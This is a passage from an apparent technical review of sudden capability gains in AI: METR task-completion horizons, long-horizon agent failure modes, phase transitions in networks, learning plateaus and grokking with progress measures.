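A suite can locate a 50 per cent horizon only if it includes enough tasks that the agent fails. When an agent completes nearly every task, the estimated horizon lies at or beyond the length of the longest tasks and depends heavily on a few results or on the assumed shape of the curve. METR, which tracks the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned there in September 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite then in use. METR (2026) had replaced the original suite with that one in January and found the same doubling time of 196 days over the full series since GPT-2.

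Individual estimates depend heavily on the tasks. In Zhao's fits, which differ somewhat from METR's own, GPT-5 has a horizon of 121 minutes on the older release and 241 minutes on the newer one. GPT-5.2 has a horizon of 1,029 minutes, or about 17 hours, which is already past the limit.

METR extended its measurements in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Faisal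 (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes to The Information the claim that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, so the claim is third-hand. The human times for the new long tasks are also estimates, and Zhao's results changed depending on where the human times came from.

Horizons on a test suite may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that they don't, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google in which agents manage far shorter tasks. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied. Suites like METR's consist largely of tasks that a program can score, which Naam thinks selects for clear-cut work.

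### Failures that change with length

If long tasks failed for different reasons from short ones, we would not expect a constant failure rate. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and plotted success against the number of subtasks.

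As subtasks were added, success generally held steady or declined gently at first, then collapsed. The collapse came after very few subtasks on websites and after more of them in operating systems and databases. If subtasks were independent and equally difficult, each drop would be smaller than the one before. With a 90 per cent chance of success on each subtask, for example, the overall rate would fall from 90 to 81 to 73 per cent. The observed pattern suggests that later subtasks are harder or that having more of them makes each one harder. Part of the pattern may come from measuring length in subtasks, because an extra subtask can add several actions and the agent must also keep track of all the joined tasks.

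Wang and colleagues also used a language model to sort failures into seven kinds. They conclude that planning and memory errors become dominant as tasks grow longer. For example, an agent told never to alter a database's payment records may propose changing them many steps later, even though the instruction is still in its context. Such failures are rare in short tasks. The accompanying chart divides failures by domain and pools tasks of different lengths, so it cannot show that the mix of errors changes with length. The model's labels agreed well with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the comparison covered only 40 failures.

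If the conclusion is right, we cannot predict success on long tasks from step accuracy on short ones, and real jumps in ability are possible. For example, an agent that fails every long task because it loses track of early instructions could improve abruptly when its developers fix its memory, with little change on short tasks.

### How sudden a gain the chain can explain

If steps are independent, success on a task of fixed length rises from 10 to 90 per cent when the error rate per step falls about 22-fold, whatever the length. If the length of manageable tasks doubles every seven months because error rates halve, this rise takes about 31 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it takes about 16. A chain of steps can therefore explain very fast growth in the length of manageable tasks, but it predicts a fairly gradual rise in success on any one task.

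The consistency between repeated runs suggests that success changes more sharply on individual tasks than on average. If Zhao's model holds and a better agent performs as if every task had become shorter by the same factor, then with GPT-5's estimated 1/k of 0.30, success on a single task would rise from 10 to 90 per cent while the horizon grew about two and a half times. For average success over all tasks of the same length to rise as much, the horizon would have to grow about 50-fold, because different tasks improve at different times. Someone who tries the same task on each new model could therefore see a sudden gain even though the average rises gradually.

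Assuming that steps succeed or fail independently is therefore a reasonable first approximation for how average success declines with task length, but it doesn't explain well why a particular task fails. An agent may fail the same task repeatedly because it lacks one skill, because errors build up as it works, or because the task is harder than the time a human needs for it suggests. Zhao proposes an experiment to separate these causes by cutting the same task to several lengths, running each version many times, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

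## What a phase transition is, and what it would mean in a network

Some explanations attribute a sudden gain in ability to the structure of the task, such as the number of skills, tokens or steps it requires. The other leading explanation is that the network abruptly reorganises internally, which researchers often call a phase transition. The term has an exact definition in physics, and many of the changes called phase transitions in machine learning do not meet it.

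### Jumps, thresholds and crossovers

A phase is a regime in which a large system behaves in one stable way. Ice and liquid water, for example, are two phases of water. The experimenter varies a control parameter, often temperature. An order parameter is a measured quantity used to distinguish the phases, usually because it is zero in one and non-zero in the other. For an iron magnet it is the magnetisation, which is zero above a critical temperature.

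In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a continuous (second-order) transition, it grows from zero without a jump, as magnetisation does when iron cools. A crossover is a fast but smooth change with no exact threshold. For example, at pressures above about 220 atmospheres, heated water thins from a liquid-like to a gas-like fluid without boiling.

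Landau theory derives both kinds of transition from a cost function. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, introduce it for use with neural networks. Each value m of the order parameter has a cost s(m), and its probability is proportional to exp(−Λ × s(m)), where Λ grows with the size of the system. The most probable value is the one with the lowest cost. A simple cost function for a continuous transition is

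s(m) = (r/2)m² + (1/4)m⁴

where r depends on the control parameter. While r is positive, the lowest point is at m = 0. Once r is negative, there are two lowest points, at m = ±√(−r). The order parameter is therefore 0.1 when r = −0.01 and 0.5 when r = −0.25. Near the threshold the bottom of the curve is almost flat, so m fluctuates widely, and these fluctuations can give a warning.

Adding another term gives a first-order transition:

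s(m) = (r/2)m² − (1/4)m⁴ + (1/6)m⁶

As r falls below 0.25, a second valley forms away from zero. At r = 0.1875 the two valleys are equally deep, and the most probable value of m jumps from 0 to 0.87. The valley at zero remains until r reaches 0, so a system can stay in the old phase after the new one becomes more probable, just as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point.

### Why a true jump needs an infinite system

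In a finite system, the average of the order parameter changes smoothly. Suppose that the two valleys are equally wide and that the difference in their costs is g(x − x₀), where x is the control parameter, x₀ the threshold and g a constant. The probability of the new phase is then

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Λg(x − x₀)))

This probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a width of 4.39 ÷ (Λg). Doubling Λ halves the width, and the curve becomes a jump only as Λ goes to infinity. By contrast, adding skills to a task cannot narrow its rise beyond a fixed limit.

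*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives a strict example in neural networks. Each layer of an untrained network multiplies its input by a random matrix that preserves length, scales the result by a gain g, and applies tanh, a function that flattens large values. If g is below 1, activity dies out as it passes through the layers. If g is above 1, it persists however deep the network is. The gain is the control parameter, the remaining activity is the order parameter, and depth is the system size. With a gain of 0.99, at most 37 per cent of a signal's strength survives 100 layers, and at most 0.004 per cent survives 1,000, so the boundary at g = 1 becomes sharper with depth. This transition affects how well signals travel through a network before training, but it doesn't by itself give the network any ability.

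Physicists test for a phase transition by measuring how the width and position of a sudden change vary with system size, a method called finite-size scaling. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists it among the tools for analysing emergence. In a trained network, "size" could mean the number of weights, the length of the text or the amount of data, so researchers proposing a theory have to specify which one matters.

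### Three uses in machine learning

Researchers apply the term to three kinds of change, which need different evidence.

| Use | What varies | What changes | When it becomes a true jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preferred solution | Amount of data or a design setting | The most probable solution | As the system grows without limit |
| Escape from a plateau | Training time | Strength of a learned connection | As initial weights shrink to zero, with time measured relative to the wait |
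| Loose use | Any quantity | Performance | No limit specified |

Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence belongs in the last row. Physicists would not treat training time as an ordinary control parameter, because they let a system settle at each temperature before measuring it, whereas a network in training is still changing.

The preferred solution can change without any solution gradually improving. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression, where the preferred rule is the one with the smallest total length, counting both the rule and whatever it leaves unexplained. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits unexplained per example, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. Both total 1,600 bits at 3,000 examples, so the preferred rule switches from the simple one to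 the complex one as the amount of data passes that point.

In Bayesian statistics, the probability of a rule halves with every extra bit of total description length. If each example saves exactly 0.3 bits, the complex rule's probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 21 examples. If the two rules were ten times as long, the threshold would move to 30,000 examples but the rise would still take about 21, making the change ten times sharper relative to the threshold. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

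### A jump in how attention copies

Lavie and colleagues analyzed such a change in an attention head that learns to copy. The network has one layer and one head. It receives a sequence of random tokens and must output the previous token at each position. This kind of copying is the first stage of an induction head, which a later section describes.

The control parameter is the number of training sequences. The order parameter is the strength of copying, which measures how far attention has moved from being spread equally over every position towards the previous position alone. Lavie and colleagues start from a probability distribution over random weights and calculate how the training data change it. The result is a penalty for each attention pattern. One part of the penalty is for structure, and the other is for wrong answers and counts for more as the data increase.

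In a standard network, a function called softmax computes the attention proportions. With little data, the lowest point is near equal attention. As the data increases, a second valley forms at strong copying, and at about 300 training sequences the two are equally deep. The theory therefore predicts a first-order transition. The researchers trained separate networks on different amounts of data with Adam, a common training algorithm, and the networks jumped at about the predicted point. Their loss also dropped abruptly, and because loss is a continuous metric, all-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused the drop.

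For linear attention, which omits the softmax, the theory predicts a continuous transition at about 23 sequences. There the network begins to attend equally to the whole sequence, so it can use the frequency of each token. (The description of the experiments gives about 100 instead.) Copying then takes over gradually, with the changeover estimated at 322 sequences. Lavie and colleagues call this later change a crossover because the symmetry that the first transition broke cannot break again.

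Both networks have the same task, so the number of skills it requires cannot explain why one changes abruptly and the other gradually. This is good evidence that a network's design can determine how abruptly it changes, at least in a very simple case.

The case is simple in several ways. The theory assumes very wide token representations, long sequences and strong noise, and it averages over all possible training examples instead of using a particular set. The tokens are random, unlike those in real text, and the network receives the correct copy as its target, so it doesn't have to learn that copying helps predict the next token. The theory also identifies the best pattern but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. For linear attention, the researchers reported only the runs that reached the lowest valley. With softmax attention, every run reached it, although runs can in principle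 get stuck in the old valley after a first-order transition.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying under softmax is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This is too strong, because their own formula predicts the threshold from the sequence length, the number of different tokens and the model's settings. For long sequences of length L, the threshold grows roughly as L × (ln L)². Their results do support the weaker claim that networks trained on too little data may show no gradual rise in copying to extrapolate from. Their conclusion also concerns separate networks trained on different amounts of data, so it does not rule out warning signs within a single training run.

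### When the representation changes but accuracy does not

A network can also switch to a different internal method without any change in its score. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. A 12-hour clock works the same way, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

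Many of the networks represented the numbers as points around a circle, but they used the circle in different ways. In the Clock method, the network adds the angles of the two points, which requires multiplying their coordinates. In the Pizza method, it takes the midpoint between them. For numbers a and b at angles wa and wb, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The sum a + b determines which line through the centre the midpoint lies on, and the network can identify that line using absolute values instead of multiplication. The difference a − b determines how far the midpoint is from the centre. When two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the answer is unreliable, so the network combines several circles. When the researchers kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, compared with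 91.4 per cent with three circles. A Clock network with three circles scored 100 per cent.

To vary the method, Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. The share of ordinary attention was the control parameter. They used two measures to tell the methods apart. One is higher when the network's confidence in the right answer depends less on a − b, and it was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks of a given width switched from Pizza to Clock. Every network in this comparison had perfect accuracy on held-out examples, so a performance curve would have been flat.

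A flat performance curve is therefore no evidence that the representation stayed the same. The study gives weaker support for a phase transition in the strict sense. Zhong and colleagues call the transitions sharp but also describe a "continuous phase change" and suggest that some networks combine both methods. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks used circular representations, and the main comparison leaves out the rest. The switching point also moved towards more attention as networks became wider. Establishing a strict transition would require showing that wider networks switch over a narrower range of attention, after allowing for this movement.

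### How two layers create a plateau

A single skill can also appear late and quickly during training, because its strength depends on a product of weights in different layers. Saxe and colleagues showed this in linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, and the correct output is s times the input. The strength of the learned connection is a = w₁w₂, and the error is (s − a)²/2. With very small training steps, each weight changes at the rate

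dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)/τ

dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)/τ

where τ sets the time scale. The growth of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are tiny, both grow slowly. By the product rule, a changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)/τ. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and w₁² + w₂² is 2a. This gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

If a starts at a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s ÷ [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) × exp(−2st/τ)]

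which reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

The table gives times for s = τ = 1, with a one-layer network, where da/dt = (s − a)/τ, for comparison.

| Network | Starting strength | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | 90% time ÷ 10% time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 21.9 |
| Two layers | 10⁻² | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Two layers | 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
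| Two layers | 10⁻¹² | 12.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 1.2 |

In every row, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2 units of time. In this example, the second layer adds a wait before the rise but doesn't make the rise any faster. The rise looks sudden because it is short compared with the wait. Halfway to the half-time, a two-layer network that starts at 10⁻⁶ has reached only 0.1 per cent of its final strength, and its error has fallen by about 0.2 per cent. The plateau therefore appears even in a continuous metric such as the error, although the logarithm of a rises steadily throughout.

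More layers can make the delay far longer. If all weights start at 0.001, a two-layer network takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10 per cent. By Saxe and colleagues' equation for deeper networks, a three-layer network takes about 1,000 units, then rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2. The combination of depth and small initial weights causes this longer delay. When Saxe and colleagues started deep linear networks with connections close to full strength, learning time hardly depended on depth.

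A linear network with many inputs and outputs can learn several independent patterns, each with its own strength s, and it learns the stronger ones first. With τ = 1 and a starting strength of 10⁻⁶, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 6.9 and one of strength 0.5 at time 13.1. The error falls, levels off and falls again, even though neither pattern requires the other.

This weakens the assumption in the combined-skills explanation that each part improves gradually, because here even a single part barely improves at first and then improves steeply. The delay comes from a product between layers, so researchers could not find its cause by dividing the task into smaller skills.

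### How far plateaus extend beyond linear networks

Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a three-layer network with tanh units, but cautioned that the match probably depends on the task. They expected their solutions to become inaccurate once such a network left its nearly linear early stage.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer a more general account in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the error is zero but the error still falls in some directions. A network learns slowly near a saddle, then speeds up as it moves away. Zhang et al. prove that any setting where a narrow network stops learning has a counterpart in every wider network of the same design. A wide network can therefore stall near a solution that needs only one unit, then move to one that needs two, and so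 on. A unit can be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head, so this part of the theory covers most common designs.

Training won't necessarily pass near these saddles. Zhang and colleagues analyse the path of training in detail only for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their first-layer weights. In linear networks, the stages depend on differences in strength between patterns in the data. If the initial weights have size ε, by the time the strongest pattern has grown to full size, the next one has reached a size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two strengths. For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.03 if the second pattern is half as strong as the first, but about 0.5 if it is 90 per cent as strong. In the second case, the network learns both patterns at almost the same time, with no clear plateau between them.

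In quadratic networks, which include a simplified form of attention, the stages come from differences between the initial weights of individual units. Changing the initial weights can make the same architecture learn smoothly, so the task and architecture alone do not determine whether learning has plateaus.

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculate how long the first plateau lasts. Its length depends on the size ε of the small initial weights and the number r of layers that start with them. The total number of layers affects only constant factors. When r is 1, the plateau does not lengthen as ε shrinks. When r is 2, its length grows as ln(1/ε), and when r is 3 or more, it grows as 1/ε^(r − 2). Making these weights ten times smaller therefore makes the plateau about ten times longer when r is 3 and a hundred times longer when r is 4.

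Their theory also predicts that a network with a single output begins to learn several features together, in fixed proportions, instead of one after another. The first escape in this case would therefore differ from the staged learning seen in linear networks. The result assumes smooth activation functions and a target with some linear correlation with the input, which excludes targets such as the product of two independent inputs that each average zero.

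Two other studies connect the plateaus to the structure of what a network learns. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, find that the best direction for escaping the first saddle has one dominant pattern in each of the deeper layers. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* conjectures that, for targets whose parts build on each other, training time grows as d^max(leap, 2), where d is the number of inputs and the leap is roughly the largest number of new inputs the network must combine at once. With 100 inputs, raising the leap from 2 to 4 would multiply the training time by about 10,000. On this view, a task with many parts causes long plateaus mainly when the network cannot learn the parts one at a time.

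### Whether the name adds anything

A sceptic can object that calling a steep curve a phase transition only redescribes it. We need an order parameter to know what has reorganised, and measurements at several sizes to tell a transition from a crossover or from a task that simply needs several skills. The objection holds for loose uses of the term, including most claims that rest on benchmark scores alone.

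The copying theory is stronger here because Lavie and colleagues derive its order parameter from the model instead of choosing it after seeing the curve. They also predict where the jump occurs for different sequence lengths and vocabularies. They argue that the type of transition matters in practice, because fluctuations should grow before a continuous transition but need not before a first-order one. Researchers could check this by training many networks close to the threshold and measuring how much they vary.

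Predicting where a change occurs does not establish that it is a phase transition, because the position of a smooth crossover can follow an equally exact law. Lavie and colleagues make this point about studies of induction heads that derive how training time grows with sequence length. However, Lavie and colleagues' own charts also compare the predicted and observed positions of the boundary. Measuring how the jump narrows as sequences grow longer would test the theory more directly.

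Theories of plateaus don't depend on whether a sudden gain is called a phase transition. Saxe and colleagues predict the whole learning curve from the initial weights and the data, and changing the initial weights and measuring the delay before the gain would test that prediction. If a sudden gain in a real network came from this mechanism, larger initial weights should make it arrive earlier. If it came from a change in the preferred solution, the point at which it appears should depend mainly on the amount of data, provided that training runs long enough to reach that solution.

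## Progress inside the network before behaviour changes

Performance can rise suddenly without an equally sudden change inside the network. In the two-layer linear networks described above, the learned connection grows exponentially from the start, long before the error visibly falls. To look for similar growth on harder tasks, researchers need a progress measure, an internal quantity that changes steadily while performance is still flat. The clearest examples come from small networks that learn arithmetic or logical rules.

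### Success long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill the gaps in tables of mathematical operations. In their best-known example, the table gives the result of dividing one number by another modulo 97. They trained the network on half of the entries and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show digits or which of two numbers was larger.

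Accuracy on the half of the data used for training was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. The usual chart has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the rise look steeper than it was. The climb may have taken several times as many steps as the plateau.

All-or-nothing scoring did not create this plateau. The held-out loss, a continuous metric, got worse for most of it, rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

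The delay is longer when the network has less training data. On a table of permutations, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make the delay five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to the training method.

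### How a network adds with waves

To see what happens during the plateau, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network learned the Clock method from the previous section, which places numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

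For numbers a and b, the network first represents the sine and cosine of wa and wb, where w is 2π/113 multiplied by a whole number k. Its attention and later layers then combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

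The score is highest, at 1, when c equals a + b modulo 113.

A smaller modulus makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which equals 2, and let w be 2π/7. The cosines of 5w and 4w are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 2w, so the network obtains the position of 2 on the circle without computing 9. The table gives the scores from this wave and from a second wave of twice the frequency.

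| Candidate answer | First wave | Second wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding a second wave raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because both waves are high only at the right answer. Modulo 113, a single wave would give a lead of just 0.0015, so a network that used only one would have almost no margin for error. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

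They checked this account by intervening in the network. Scores built from the five waves alone explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

### Two measures and three phases

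Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for its parts in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the researchers keep only the five key frequencies in the output. It falls as the waves become able to solve the task by themselves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the researchers remove those frequencies and keep everything else. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, and rises as it comes to rely on the waves.

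| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat while the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the wave algorithm. Performance on held-out data jumped only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. Weight decay favours the wave algorithm because it needs smaller weights for the same accuracy. In these experiments, networks without weight decay or other regularisation did not grok.

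Some internal quantities changed quickly. The sum of the squared weights fell sharply during cleanup, while the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies. The slope of the restricted loss curve also changed at the start of the transition. The evidence therefore supports a long, gradual build-up of much of the useful structure, followed by a faster internal change.

The explanation is also incomplete. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training data to remove the gap between training and held-out loss, both losses still dropped sharply after a delay. Leftover memorisation can't explain a delay that also affects the training examples. One candidate explanation is the plateau that Saxe and colleagues derived from small initial weights.

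Neither measure could have given advance warning in this form, because the researchers needed the finished network to learn which frequencies mattered. They acknowledge that they could not predict when the transition would occur.

### How steady growth produces a jump

A network answers correctly when the right option has the highest score, however small its lead. Suppose the waves give the right answer a lead that grows steadily from 0 to 2 over 10,000 steps, while what remains of the network's memorisation favours some wrong answer by an amount that differs between unseen examples. If that amount is between 0.9 and 1.1 for every example, accuracy goes from 0 to 100 per cent between steps 4,500 and 5,500. If it is spread evenly from 0 to 2, accuracy rises steadily throughout the run. Accuracy jumps in the first case because the amounts are similar, so the right answer overtakes the wrong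 one at about the same time in every example.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, make this argument formally and propose a reason why the useful structure keeps growing after the network has fitted its training data. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit. For a two-layer network, the share of each component of the target that remains as error is about

2λ ÷ (Λ + 2λ)

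where λ is the (suitably scaled) weight decay and Λ measures how strongly small weight changes can move the output along that component. With λ at 0.01, a component with Λ = 1 keeps 2 per cent of its error, while one with Λ = 0.01 keeps 67 per cent. The remaining error then strengthens the weak components that the task needs. Whether it does so depends on the sign of one coefficient, which the theory assumes to be positive.

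The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, so halving either one should double the delay. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern in a grid of 7,560 small networks and another of 1,890 transformers. In a separate network that added modulo 97, wave-like structure strengthened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was flat for much of that time.

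Pracher and colleagues point out that the timing depends on learning rate and weight decay in the same way in linear models with fixed features, so the timing result does not show that the network is learning new features. Weight decay also cannot explain every case, since Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example.

### Parallelograms and a threshold in the data

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier explanation of why the amount of data matters. Its simplest model represents each number as a vector. To add two numbers, the model adds their vectors and passes the result to a decoder network, which produces the answer. Suppose the model has learned that 6 + 8 is 14 but has never seen 5 + 9. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, the decoder must answer 14 to both problems. The four vectors then form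 a parallelogram.

The researchers measured the quality of a representation by the share of possible parallelograms it contains. Random vectors score about 0, and vectors equally spaced along a line score 1. Accuracy calculated from the vectors alone closely matched the accuracy of the trained networks over a range of training-set sizes.

Each pair of training sums with the same answer adds an equation that the vectors must satisfy. With too few equations, many arrangements fit the training data, and most of them don't generalise. Liu and colleagues calculated that, for the numbers 0 to 9, the equations begin to force the vectors onto a line when the training data includes about 40 per cent of the sums. Trained networks changed at about the same percentage.

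Above that threshold, the theory describes the approach to the line as a sum of components that each shrink as exp(−λt), where λ is that component's rate of learning. The slowest component sets the waiting time, and after three of its time constants about 5 per cent of it remains. More data generally raises the slowest rate, which fits the shorter delays that Power and colleagues observed. The threshold is thus a property of the data, and progress towards the solution is smooth during any one run.

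Liu and colleagues also mapped the results of training at different learning rates and weight decays. They named four regions, which they call phases:

- comprehension, where training and held-out accuracy pass 90 per cent within 1,000 steps of each other
- grokking, where held-out accuracy passes 90 per cent later than that
- memorisation, where only training accuracy does
- confusion, where neither does

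Grokking occurred at training settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, which suggests that poor settings cause the long delay before the network generalises. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, strong dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) cut the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

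In that transformer, a plot of the two main directions of variation showed no structure at first, then a circle when the network generalised. This can be consistent with the gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues found, because the plot shows only the largest directions, and wave structure can grow for a long time before it dominates them. When Liu and colleagues projected the initial random vectors onto the final directions, some of the structure was already present.

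### What later work confirmed and disputed

Later studies support gradual learning but disagree about whether delayed generalisation always involves a new representation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it on arithmetic. They trace the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They think representation learning makes grokking especially dramatic on arithmetic tasks.

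The delay can occur without a learned representation. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression, which only reweights its inputs, and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that is not a neural network. A late rise in held-out accuracy is therefore poor evidence of internal reorganisation unless researchers also measure the representation.

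In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured progress in the network's internal representation separately from the readout, the final layer that turns the representation into an answer. At each checkpoint, they trained a new linear classifier on the network's internal activity and compared its accuracy with the network's own. They also measured how well the classes stayed separate when the activity was reduced to fewer dimensions. The tasks were modular addition, sparse parity and combining permutations.

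On these tasks the representation improved slowly before grokking began, while the readout fitted the training examples too closely. This is evidence against a popular theory in which the network's features stay almost fixed at first and then start to change, and it is consistent with gradual circuit formation. Chou and colleagues also re-examined an earlier case of grokking on handwritten digits. They concluded that the delay there was an artefact of unusual training settings, which had first damaged the representation and misaligned the readout.

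### A task that gives no credit for partial knowledge

In modular addition, even a few waves help the network, because each one adds to the right answer's lead. In sparse parity, the network receives a string of n random bits, each 1 or −1, and must report the product of k of them without being told which. The product is 1 if an even number of the chosen bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. Identifying only some of the k bits does not help the network predict the product.

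Suppose the label is the product of three input bits, each either 1 or −1. Knowing one or even two of these bits tells you nothing about the label, because the rest are equally likely to multiply to 1 or −1. The product of any wrong set of bits, even one that differs from the right set by a single bit, matches the label exactly half the time. With 50 input bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three.

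*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the gradient (the direction in which the training algorithm changes the weights) differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, even though no single bit predicts the label. Training therefore does not search at random until it finds the right set.

The smallest useful example has five bits, two of them relevant, and a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. The neuron is active only when most of the bits are 1. Training changes the weight of bit i in proportion to the average, over all inputs, of

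label × xᵢ × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not)

For a relevant bit, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves the other relevant one. The remaining bit is more often 1 when the neuron is active, so the average is 0.19. For an irrelevant bit, the product contains three bits, and the average is −0.06. So from the first step, the relevant weights grow and the irrelevant ones shrink, while accuracy is still at chance.

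The difference shrinks as n and k increase. In this one-neuron setting it is about n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. This is slow, but far faster than searching blindly through all possible weights, which would take time exponential in n.

During the plateau, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose steadily while loss and accuracy were flat, and its growth distinguished these networks from networks trained on random labels. Several other results contradict random search:

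- Blind search among sets would have its highest chance of success at the first step. About 7 per cent of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start.
- The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights. Runs with the same initial weights took similar times even when they saw different examples.
- Wider networks did not find the answer in proportion to their width, as they would if each neuron were an independent searcher.

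These results rule out random search for the small problems tested, most of which had at most 30 bits and four relevant ones. They also show that parity does not always cause a plateau. In networks whose 100 or 1,000 units raised their input to the k-th power, the error fell from the start.

### How the plateau becomes sharper with size

Barak and colleagues also analysed a simplified network that allows an exact calculation. It divides the bits into k equal blocks, each with one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums. If all weights start at 1, every relevant weight w grows at the rate

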